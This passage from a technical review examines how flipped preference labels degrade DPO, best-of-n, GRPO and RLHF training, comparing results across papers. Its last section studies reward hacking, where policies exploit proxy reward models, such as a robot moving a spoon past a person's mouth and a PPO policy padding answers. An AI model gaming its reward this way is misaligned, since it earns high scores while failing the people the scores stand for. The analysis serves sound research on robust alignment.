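*When Human Preferences Flip* repeats the figure in its introduction, again without the range, but in percentages instead of points: a 10% increase in the flipping ratio can cause a 30% decrease in the win rate. Read literally, this is a different result, because a 10% increase from a noise rate of 40% gives 44%, not 50%, and a 30% decrease from a win rate of 80% gives 56%, not 50%.

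The effect of label noise on win rate also varied within that paper's own experiments. The chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, and the first ten points of flips lowered a small DPO policy's win rate by 7 points on one dataset and 53 on another. Low noise can therefore lower win rate by more than thirty points under some conditions, but Gao and colleagues did not find such a drop in theirs.

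*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats another number from the same abstract. It cites Gao and colleagues for the claim that usually 20 to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are wrong. Gao and colleagues collected error rates from earlier studies and did not measure this share themselves. Many of those rates describe AI annotators and reward models. For crowd workers who compared chatbot answers, they cite error rates of 19 to 37%.

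Most of the range from 20 to 40% noise lies before the steep part of Gao and colleagues' curve. A reader who sees the two numbers together could think that ten more points of noise would lower win rate by thirty points on a typical dataset.

### Where human data belong on the curve

Experiments with human labels usually start in the middle of this curve. Suppose 30% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, which is near the top of the range that Im and Li cite for HH-RLHF. If an experimenter flips 10% of the labels at random, some flips correct existing mistakes, so the share of wrong labels rises only to 34%.

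| Flip rate | Total noise with clean labels at the start | Total with 15% baseline noise | Total with 30% baseline noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 34% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| 40% | 40% | 43% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the noise from 30% to 34% should lower the win rate by far less than thirty points. If each added point of noise in this range lowers the win rate by one to two points, the total drop is four to eight points. An experimenter who sees such a small drop might conclude that DPO tolerates noise well, even though the baseline noise had already lowered the win rate.

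Baseline noise also spreads the steep part of the curve over more flips. If 30% of the labels are wrong at the start, total noise reaches 40% at a flip rate of 25% and 50% at a flip rate of 50%. A loss of 20 to 30 points of win rate over that range is 8 to 12 points for every ten points of flips. Ten points of flips in such a dataset are therefore unlikely to lower the win rate by thirty points, even if Gao and colleagues' curve applies exactly.

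*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that performance sometimes improved as label noise increased. According to the paper, the original annotations were already very noisy, so the "noiseless" condition was not clean, and the added noise discouraged the model from fitting accidental patterns. Some of the requests in its tasks were ambiguous, such as a preference for "midday calls", which might or might not include the late morning. The improvement could also be chance, and the theory of uniform flips does not predict one when data is plentiful.

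Baseline noise does not explain every small loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* reports that plain DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF fell only from 84.5% to 79.6% as the flip rate rose to 40%. Even with 30% baseline noise, that flip rate would bring the total to 46%, where Gao and colleagues' curve implies a loss of well over ten points. The experiments must differ in other ways that matter, such as the policy, the judge or the kind of responses in the pairs.

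### Stronger regularization did not help

Machine learning researchers often respond to noisy labels with regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. Gao and colleagues tried raising $\beta$, the strength of DPO's KL penalty, and the dropout rate, the share of the network's units switched off at random at each training step. Their standard dropout rate was 10%.

Neither a stronger KL penalty nor more dropout reduced the damage from wrong labels. The stronger penalty generally made no useful difference, and in some cases it lowered the win rate, including on TL;DR with uniform flips. More dropout clearly lowered the win rate.

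The DPO loss may explain why a larger $\beta$ fails. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty therefore cannot stop a policy from fitting a wrong label if training continues long enough. A larger $\beta$ also weakens what the policy learns from correct labels. In the idealized case above, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 at a noise rate of 40% lowers the chance of writing the better response from 69% to 60%.

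Wang and colleagues change how the loss treats labels that the policy strongly disagrees with. Writing $\Delta$ for the reward margin that DPO assigns to a pair and $\eta$ for an assumed noise rate, their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

When the assumed noise rate $a$ is 0, the new loss is the same as ordinary DPO. If a policy scores the better response 2 points higher, a flipped label produces a gradient about seven times as large as a correct label does under ordinary DPO. With $a = 0.3$, the new loss reduces that ratio to about two.

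A developer does not need to know the exact noise rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still has the right solution if the true rate is lower than the assumed one. But they assume that without noise the better response would always win. This holds for gold labels like those of Gao and colleagues, but human annotators often have good reason to disagree.

### Removing doubtful pairs

Gao and colleagues had more success with data filtering, though not against uniform flips. They used the gold model's scores to estimate how clearly one response was better than the other, and removed pairs for which this confidence was below a threshold. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost 20% of the data.

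Uniform flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so filtering left the noise rate unchanged and the policy did not improve. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, filtering at a threshold of 0.8 consistently raised the win rate, even though it removed more than half of the data. A threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs and made the policy worse.

A developer could not copy this filter exactly, because it relies on the gold model. Anyone with such a model could find every flip by comparing its choices with the labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 more realistic cleaning methods on four public preference datasets, without adding any flips. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored the resulting policies with a separate reward model.

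One method trained eight reward models on the dataset itself and removed the pairs with the smallest or most negative average margins. This raised the policy's average score on three datasets and lowered it on UltraFeedback, mostly by small amounts. Filtering with a committee of six public reward models worked better. When Yeh and Li removed every pair whose label conflicted with the rankings of most of the six models, the average score rose on all four datasets, from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the gain may come from scoring tendencies that the committee shares with the reward model used to score the policies.

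Reversing the suspect labels was riskier than removing the pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing the labels that the same committee flagged cut the policy's average score to 3.18, about half its score without any cleaning.

### Other models and training methods

Gao and colleagues tested only DPO and only T5 models. They expected PPO, SLiC and IPO to give similar results, because these methods optimize essentially the same objective, but left this for others to check.

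Later work supports the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop in win rate. Im and Li found a similar shape with DPO, IPO and SLiC, but they measured accuracy on short answers, and a policy's win rate could behave differently. The size of the drop seems to depend on the method. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4 points and IPO's by up to 5.0. The DPO result is about seven points per ten points of flips, which fits the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve.

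Gao and colleagues also added only one kind of noise at a time and noted that real datasets may contain several. Experiments that flip human labels do mix kinds of noise, because the random flips are added to the annotators' own mistakes. But the researchers who run them don't know how many mistakes the annotators made or on which pairs, so they can't tell how much of the damage each kind of noise causes.

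## How much do DPO and RLHF lose in later experiments?

In experiments from 2026, flipping 20% of the labels usually lowered a DPO policy's win rate by five to nine points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 16 to 19 points. There is less evidence about RLHF with a separate reward model. Most of it comes from best-of-$n$ sampling, and the rest from one small reinforcement learning experiment that didn't use PPO.

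These results come from four papers that each propose a training method meant to withstand wrong labels. This section mainly covers how the ordinary methods did in those papers' tests. All four add flips to public datasets that already contain some wrong labels, so even their 0% condition is noisy, unlike the gold labels that Gao and colleagues used.

### Win rates in four papers

Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback. A judge compared policies trained on flipped labels with DPO policies trained on the original labels. The policies trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons at a 10% flip rate, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. The win rate at 0% is 50% by construction, because both sides of the comparison are the same policies.

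Wang and colleagues tested two models on both HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR, with 0, 20 and 40% of the preference labels flipped. GPT-5 compared each policy with its starting policy on 1,000 prompts. To check GPT-5's verdicts, three people judged 100 responses from one DPO policy trained with 40% flips. They gave it a win rate of 62.6%, and GPT-5 gave it 62.0%.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether the policy's response or the dataset's chosen response was safer.

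Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 0% and 20% of the preference labels flipped. At 20%, they report results for SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. They evaluated the models on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which by default compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and can adjust the win rate for length.

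The last column of the table shows how much the win rate falls for each 10-point rise in the flip rate, with separate figures for flip rates up to 20% and above 20%.

| Experiment | Model | Data | Compared with | Judge | Win rate as flips rise | Loss per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | DPO on original labels | Skywork reward model | 50.0% → 41.7% (20%) → 34.5% (30%) | 4.2, then 7.2 |
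| Wang and colleagues, DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 85.4% → 80.4% (20%) → 69.8% (40%) | 2.5, then 5.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 72.2% → 64.6% (20%) → 56.1% (40%) | 3.8, then 4.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 75.4% → 68.2% (20%) → 58.2% (40%) | 3.6, then 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 73.9% → 65.4% (20%) → 54.5% (40%) | 4.3, then 5.5 |
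| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20 | Llama-3.2-3B | HH-RLHF | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 80.0% → 78.3% (20%) → 69.7% (40%) | 0.9, then 4.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20 | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 79.4% → 76.4% (20%) → 69.1% (40%) | 1.5, then 3.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20 | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 63.4% → 55.5% (20%) → 43.9% (40%) | 4.0, then 5.8 |
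| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20 | Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 81.3% → 76.2% (20%) → 63.3% (40%) | 2.6, then 6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | HH-RLHF | Starting policy | GPT-5 | 55.0% → 54.0% (20%) → 48.5% (40%) | 0.5, then 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, DPO | Pythia-2.8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Dataset's chosen response | GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% → 43.2% (20%) → 41.8% (30%) | 0.5, then 1.3 |
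| Cho and colleagues, SimPO | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 32.1% → 25.1% (20%) | 3.5 |

In all 11 rows that go beyond a 20% flip rate, win rate fell faster after that point than before it, as the theory of uniform flips predicts. None of the losses comes close to the thirty points that Gao and colleagues saw at a 50% flip rate, but none of these experiments tested that rate.

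### Comparing the results on one scale

The only rows that can be compared directly are those with the same comparison policy, judge and data, such as Wang and colleagues' DPO and best-of-20 results for one model and dataset. The others need converting. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can estimate how often each policy would beat the same kind of policy trained on the original labels, which is what Luo and colleagues measured directly. For a win rate of $w_0$ with the original labels and $w_\varepsilon$ with flipped ones, the estimate is

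$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}, \qquad d = \log\frac{w_0}{1-w_0} - \log\frac{w_\varepsilon}{1-w_\varepsilon}.$$

For example, when the Llama model's win rate on HH-RLHF falls from 85.4% to 80.4%, its log-odds fall from 1.77 to 1.41. The difference of 0.35 corresponds to a 41% win rate against the policy trained on the original labels.

| Experiment | At 20% flips | At the highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DPO (measured) | 42% | 34.5% (30% flips) |
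| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Llama, HH-RLHF | 41% | 28% (40% flips) |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Llama, TL;DR | 41% | 33% (40% flips) |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Qwen, HH-RLHF | 41% | 31% (40% flips) |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Qwen, TL;DR | 40% | 30% (40% flips) |
| Cho and colleagues, SimPO | 41% | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, DPO | 49% | 48% (30% flips) |
| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20, Llama | 46–47% | 37% (40% flips) |
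| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20, Qwen | 42% | 28–31% (40% flips) |
| Wang and colleagues, GRPO, Qwen | 49% | 44% (40% flips) |

Apart from Liu and colleagues' result, the DPO and SimPO results at 20% flips all lie between 40 and 42%, although the models, datasets and judges differ. This close agreement is partly luck, because sampling error alone gives each of Wang and colleagues' converted DPO results a standard error of two to three points. Random judge errors also make the damage look smaller than it is. Still, a reasonable working estimate is that a DPO policy trained with 20% flips loses about three in five comparisons with one trained on the original labels.

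Two experiments from earlier sections fall outside this pattern. Liang and colleagues saw DPO lose up to 14.4 points with 20% of labels flipped, while *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* reports a drop of only about five points with 40% flipped.

Liu and colleagues measured a small loss because DPO had hardly improved their policy to begin with. Before any preference training, Pythia-2.8B already had a win rate of 40.2% against the dataset's chosen responses. DPO on the original labels raised it to 44.2%, so flipping labels could undo a gain of only four points.

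The flips did more damage on the other safety measure, in which a classifier, MD-Judge, labeled responses to 798 prompts as safe or unsafe. It labeled 73.3% of the untrained model's responses unsafe, compared with 57.1% after DPO on the original labels and 69.1% after DPO with 30% flips. The flips therefore removed about three-quarters of the improvement in safety. A second classifier, made by Nvidia, showed a similar proportional loss. The win rate fell by only 2.4 points over the same range, so win rate alone would suggest that the flips did little harm.

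### Reward models and reinforcement learning

To test reward models, Wang and colleagues had the starting policy write 20 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-20). Flipped labels usually did less harm with this method than with DPO. At a 40% flip rate, best-of-20 lost 10.3 points with the Llama model on both datasets, while DPO lost about 16. With the Qwen model the losses were closer, and on HH-RLHF best-of-20 lost slightly more than DPO.

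Best-of-20 may hold up better because wrong labels can only change which of the policy's normal responses the reward model picks, not how the policy writes. Smaller margins alone don't affect that choice. Best-of-20 also optimizes only mildly, with a KL divergence of about 2 by the best-of-$n$ formula, far below the 8.4 that Coste and colleagues reached. A reinforcement learning algorithm can push a policy much further toward responses that the reward model overrates.

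One of the best-of-20 results is hard to explain with uniform flips alone. At a 40% flip rate, the responses that the Qwen reward model chose on HH-RLHF won 43.9% of comparisons with the starting policy's default output. A reward model that had learned nothing would choose at random, which should give about 50%. Perhaps the default output came from a more careful sampling method, in which case random choices would win less than 50%. The reward model may also have learned a harmful tendency during its three passes through the data. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the result.

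They also ran one experiment with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. With a standard reward model trained on the original labels, the policy's win rate against its starting point was 55.0%. It fell to 54.0% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 48.5% with 40% flipped, which erased the policy's small gain. With 1,000 prompts, the one-point drop is well within sampling error, but the 6.5-point drop probably isn't.

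This experiment says little about RLHF in general because it used only two responses per prompt. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. With scores $r_1 > r_2$, the average lies halfway between them, and each score is exactly one standard deviation away:

$$\frac{r_1 - \frac{r_1+r_2}{2}}{\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}} = 1, \qquad \frac{r_2 - \frac{r_1+r_2}{2}}{\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}} = -1.$$

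A margin of 0.1 then has the same effect as a margin of 4. Flips most visibly affect a reward model by shrinking its margins, which could not have affected this policy but could affect one trained with PPO.

None of the four papers trains a policy with PPO. Coste and colleagues optimized policies against reward models trained with 25% flips, but two flip rates, 0 and 25%, are too few to show how policy performance changes as the rate rises. The DPO results can't fill this gap, because PPO doesn't train the policy directly on the labels.

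### Does longer training do more damage?

The DPO loss gives a reason to expect that it does. As in reward model training, a pair's push is one minus the probability given to the recorded choice. At the start of training, every margin is zero and all pairs push equally, so if 20% of the labels are flipped, they supply 20% of the total push. Suppose the policy has then learned a margin of 1 in favor of the better response in every pair. Correct labels now push with a strength of 0.27 and flipped ones with 0.73, so the flipped labels supply

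$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.73}{0.2 \times 0.73 + 0.8 \times 0.27} \approx 40\%$$

of the total. At a margin of 1.39 they supply half, and the two sides cancel. A policy that could only treat all pairs alike would stop there. A large language model can continue by memorizing individual pairs, including the flipped ones.

Liu and colleagues observed a similar concentration when they ran DPO for three passes on Pythia-2.8B. The 30% of pairs with the largest gradients in each batch supplied a growing share of the total gradient energy, while the policy's accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. This doesn't prove that wrong labels were responsible, because pairs with large gradients may be difficult rather than mislabeled.

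Luo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they trained policies for both one and two passes at each flip rate. The judge compared every policy with two-pass policies trained on the original labels. Against these opponents, one-pass DPO had a win rate of 37.8% without flips and 26.4% with 30% flips. The table converts the one-pass results so that each policy is compared with an opponent trained for the same number of passes.

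| Flip rate | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 37.1% | 34.5% |

A second pass over the training data did not visibly change the damage from flipped labels at flip rates of 10% or 20%, and it increased the damage slightly at 30%. Even at 30%, stopping early would not have helped, because the second pass raised the win rate from 26.4% to 34.5%. The policy was still learning more from the correct labels than it lost to the wrong ones.

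DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs shows a faint sign of memorization. The second pass raised accuracy from 64.7% to 66.7% with the original labels but lowered it from 65.9% to 65.3% with 30% flips. Luo and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this may have limited how much the policy could memorize.

Results across papers also suggest that training length matters little at a 20% flip rate. Cho and colleagues trained for one pass, Luo and colleagues for two, and Wang and colleagues for three, yet their converted win rates are almost the same. However, the number of passes is only a crude measure of how much a policy changes in training. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Liu and colleagues did for policies of similar size, so their policies moved much further from the starting point than the difference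 between three passes and one would suggest. None of these experiments shows the effect of flipped labels after ten passes, when memorization should be much stronger.

### Were the baselines tuned?

Researchers who propose a robust method benefit if ordinary DPO looks fragile. Even without dishonesty, this can affect their results if they tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

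Wang and colleagues say that they searched for the best settings for every baseline at every noise level. But the search they list covers only the extra settings of the robust methods, with three values for each. Plain DPO and the standard reward model kept the same number of passes and, for each model size and dataset, the same learning rate and $\beta$. Wang and colleagues describe no separate validation set for the search. If they chose settings by test results, the robust methods also gained from reporting the best of three attempts.

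Liu and colleagues trained every method for one pass with the same $\beta$ and learning rate, which treats the methods equally but may suit some better than others. They support their own method's settings with results from Pythia-2.8B on the PKU-SafeRLHF test split, the same model and test data as in the flip experiment. Luo and colleagues took their training recipe from the paper on PLC-DPO, a rival robust method. They chose their own method's main setting from three candidates and don't describe a similar search for DPO.

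Results without any added flips suggest that some of the baselines were weak. On TL;DR with the Llama model, Wang and colleagues report a win rate of 72.2% for DPO and 86.3% for their own method. IPO, which isn't designed to handle wrong labels, reached 86.5%. On Pythia-2.8B, Liu and colleagues report 44.2% for DPO and 59.9% for their method. Wrong labels already in the data could explain part of these gaps, but IPO's result suggests that DPO's settings also lowered its win rate.

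Too little training is a likely cause in at least two of the papers. Luo and colleagues' DPO policies improved so much in a second pass through the data that one pass was clearly not enough. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues found that DPO tended to get worse as they increased the batch size, and they suggest that larger batches mix more conflicting pairs. But in a single pass, larger batches also mean fewer updates, which alone would make an undertrained policy worse.

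A weak baseline can exaggerate the damage from flips, but it can also hide it, because a policy that has learned little from its labels can't get much worse when they are wrong. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, DPO lost 2.4 points at a 30% flip rate, while their own method lost 4.8. Their method was still far ahead, with 55.1% against 41.8%, but mostly because it started ahead. The incentive to choose a weak baseline is a better reason to distrust the gap between two methods than the measured decline of either one as the flip rate rises.

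### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Robust methods are useful here because they show how much can still be learned from the flipped labels. Their results vary a good deal:

| Experiment | Flip rate | Loss with the ordinary method | Loss with the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, two passes | 30% | 15.5 points | none |
| Luo and colleagues, one pass | 30% | 11.4 points | 17.2 points |
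| Wang and colleagues, DPO, average of four | 40% | 17.1 points | 9.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, best-of-20, average of four | 40% | 14.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 30% | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Cho and colleagues | 20% | 7.0 points | 7.9 points |

In half of these comparisons, the proposed method lost more points than the ordinary one, although it finished with a higher win rate every time. With 20% of labels flipped, for example, Cho and colleagues' method fell from 35.7% to 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while SimPO fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. Their method led SimPO by 3.6 points before any labels were flipped and by 2.7 points afterward.

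The robust methods are also poor at finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues' method reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of the pairs it down-weighted had their original labels. In Cho and colleagues' test with 20% flips, only 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped. PLC-DPO held a win rate of about 54% at every flip rate after two passes, but when Luo and colleagues reconstructed its corrections from the final model, the corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. A method can therefore keep its win rate without identifying the wrong labels, perhaps by limiting the influence of any pair whose label strongly conflicts with the policy's ranking.

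The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues gives a fairer estimate of the avoidable damage because it has no head start. Without flips, it is identical to DPO. Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate in each experiment:

| Flip rate | DPO | Corrected loss | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 59% |
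| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 35% |

At a 10% flip rate, most of the damage came from how DPO handles the labels, not from missing information. At 30%, the correction recovered only about a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may come from information the flips destroyed, since they leave 19,852 pairs about as informative as 3,200 unflipped pairs. But PLC-DPO's win rate held steady on the same data, which suggests the labels still contained enough information to train a policy as good as the one ordinary DPO produces from the original labels.

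## Do flipped labels cause reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens even when reward models are trained on correct labels, but flipped labels can make it appear sooner. In AlpacaFarm, selecting more strongly for high scores began to make responses worse once 25% of the labels were flipped, but not with the unflipped labels.

Reward hacking means a policy earns high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to reward. Most research on label flipping is about one form, overoptimization, in which the proxy reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls.

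### The overoptimization curve

Researchers plot both scores against $n$ or the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score usually rises at first, because the proxy scores many responses correctly, then levels off and may fall. A developer would want to stop at the peak but can't locate it from the proxy score.

With best-of-$n$, the average proxy score rises with $n$ even if the scores are random, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. Only the gold score can show whether the selection helps.

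When Dubois and colleagues trained policies with PPO, on either human or simulated labels, performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 training steps. They also tested best-of-$n$ with up to 1,024 samples, and it performed best at around 16.

Flips could lower the peak, leaving the developer with a worse policy even after stopping at the right time. They could also move the peak to the left, so the developer has to stop sooner.

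### Overoptimization with correct labels

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found overoptimization with every proxy reward model size and every amount of training data they tried, though larger proxies and more data reduced it. Later papers disagree about whether the labels in that study contained errors. Coste and colleagues describe the labels as noise-free and present flipping labels as their only change to the study's design, while Dai and colleagues list it among studies that used label noise. Coste and colleagues are probably right, since they rebuilt the experiment and Dai and colleagues mention it only in passing.

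Dai and colleagues also found overoptimization without flips. In their main experiments, they trained proxies on gold labels, and most of the five established methods they tested, including PPO, overoptimized. The effect was milder in a test with labels from UltraFeedback and GPT-4o as the judge. The PPO policy won 50.8% of comparisons with its starting model after 79 steps but 46.8% after 158 steps, although the proxy score had kept rising. The four-point drop could partly be chance.

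Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization without flips. They trained several 44-million-parameter proxies on the same correct labels, changing only the random seed, and some overoptimized under best-of-$n$ while others didn't. Validation loss did not predict which ones would, since the proxy with the highest loss was among those that didn't overoptimize.

The clearest example comes from simulated robots. For Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a program labeled 52,326 pairs of robot movements by looking up the true reward. Reward models trained on these labels ranked 93 to 98% of test pairs correctly. The researchers then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

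| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score, so the reinforcement learning algorithm had successfully optimized the reward it was given. In most of the feeding robot's training movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Moving in that direction brings the spoon closer only until it reaches the mouth. The policy earned extra reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

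Tien and colleagues also report that noise in the preferences can make such failures worse. But their results with correct labels show that even severe reward hacking doesn't require wrong labels. Training pairs that don't cover the behavior the policy will discover are enough to cause it.

### How selection finds a reward model's errors

A proxy score can be thought of as a response's true quality plus an error. Picking the response with the highest score favors high quality, but it also favors large positive errors.

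Suppose that true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors are independent of it and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $s$. The average true quality of the selected response then exceeds that of a random response by

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.34 for 64.

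Flips make the errors larger relative to the signal. A flip rate of 25% halves small reward margins, while the random error from limited data stays about the same. If $s$ was 0.5 with the original labels, it becomes 1, and the gain from best-of-64 falls from 2.10 to 1.66. Errors of this kind make selection less useful, but the gain still rises with $n$ and never turns down.

A downturn requires errors that are rare, large and attached to bad responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of an unusual kind that the proxy scores above all others, although its true quality is 2 points below average. Best-of-16 selects such a response on 1.6% of prompts, while best-of-1,024 selects one on 64%. The table shows the average true quality of the selected response, compared with a random ordinary response, when $s = 1$ for the ordinary responses.

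| $n$ | No strange responses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 1.10 | −0.57 |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | −0.46 | −1.93 |

Among the values of $n$ shown, the peak is at $n = 64$ when one response in 1,000 is strange. When one in 250 is strange, the peak is lower and occurs at $n = 16$.

Flipped labels could cause this kind of shift. They shrink the score advantage that a reward model learns to give good responses. A smaller scoring error is then enough for a bad response to outscore a good one, so more bad responses can. The error must come from something other than the labels, because flips would also shrink an error learned from them. It could come from a tendency left over from pretraining, such as the preference for long responses that grew stronger in Wu's reward models as labels were flipped.

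Responses unlike the proxy's training data are the most likely source of large errors. In all three PPO runs that Dai and colleagues checked, the proxy agreed with the gold model much less often on these responses, and the policy produced more of them as training went on. PPO can therefore move a policy toward the responses that the proxy scores least accurately, whereas best-of-$n$ can only choose among responses that the starting policy produces.

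A PPO policy trained by Coste and colleagues gave one such response. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The reward model seemed to reward length regardless of content.

### Flip rates in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether flips cause overoptimization. They had noticed that policies trained on human labels overoptimized, while policies trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than the human ones, so they suspected that inconsistency caused the overoptimization.

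Dubois and colleagues separated the effects of two sources of inconsistency in preference labels, which were differences between simulated annotators and random label flips. They trained reward models on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and from their pool of 13 annotators, with and without flips, and tested each model with best-of-$n$. Without flips, win rates kept rising with $n$ for both the single prompt and the pool. With flips, the pool produced the strongest overoptimization, and the single prompt seemed to produce some too. They conclude that flips account for most of the overoptimization.

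They then compared flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. Overoptimization first appeared at 25% and increased roughly with the flip rate. The threshold could be anywhere between 17.5 and 25%, and it probably depends on the amount of data and the largest $n$ tested. Dubois and colleagues collected labels for only 10,000 instructions. By the data multiplier, 10,000 pairs with 25% flips are about as informative as 2,500 unflipped pairs.

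Dubois and colleagues chose AlpacaFarm's 25% flip rate because, in the same experiment, it was the lowest tested rate that reproduced the overoptimization they had seen with human labels. The figure is not an estimate of how often people choose the wrong response. Coste and colleagues also used 25%, citing the rate at which annotators disagree, and Duan and colleagues used it again in 2026. But if two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, a 25% disagreement rate would imply that each is wrong only about 15% of the time. If each were wrong 25% of the time, they would disagree on 37.5% of pairs.

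AlpacaFarm's measurements suggest that flipping 25% of its simulated labels makes them less consistent than human ones. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 26% for the simulated annotators without flips, and 43% with 25% of labels flipped. If every annotator is equally reliable on every pair, flipping about 12% of labels would match the human rate, and flipping 17.5% would give a rate of about 39%. Labels with 17.5% flipped would therefore also be less consistent than human ones, yet Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization at that flip rate.

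Random inconsistency therefore probably doesn't explain all of the overoptimization with human labels. Annotators may share biases that a policy can exploit, and random flips don't reproduce these biases. The calculation is rough because real annotators are more consistent on easy pairs than on hard ones.

Training on the noisier labels also produced a policy that people liked less. A PPO policy trained on unflipped labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of human comparisons with Davinci003, while one trained on AlpacaFarm's flipped labels won 43%. The flips may not explain the whole difference, because the labels also came from different annotators.

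### Flips with PPO and several reward models

Coste and colleagues tested whether a group of reward models is harder to exploit than a single one. They trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One used the average score and another the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

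$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of proxies and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Averaging the five proxy reward models' scores, taking the lowest score, and penalizing disagreement all prevented overoptimization under best-of-$n$ when the labels were correct, even at 12,500 samples. When 25% of the labels were flipped, averaging no longer prevented it, but the other two methods did. All five proxies learned from the same wrong labels, so they probably shared some errors that averaging couldn't remove.

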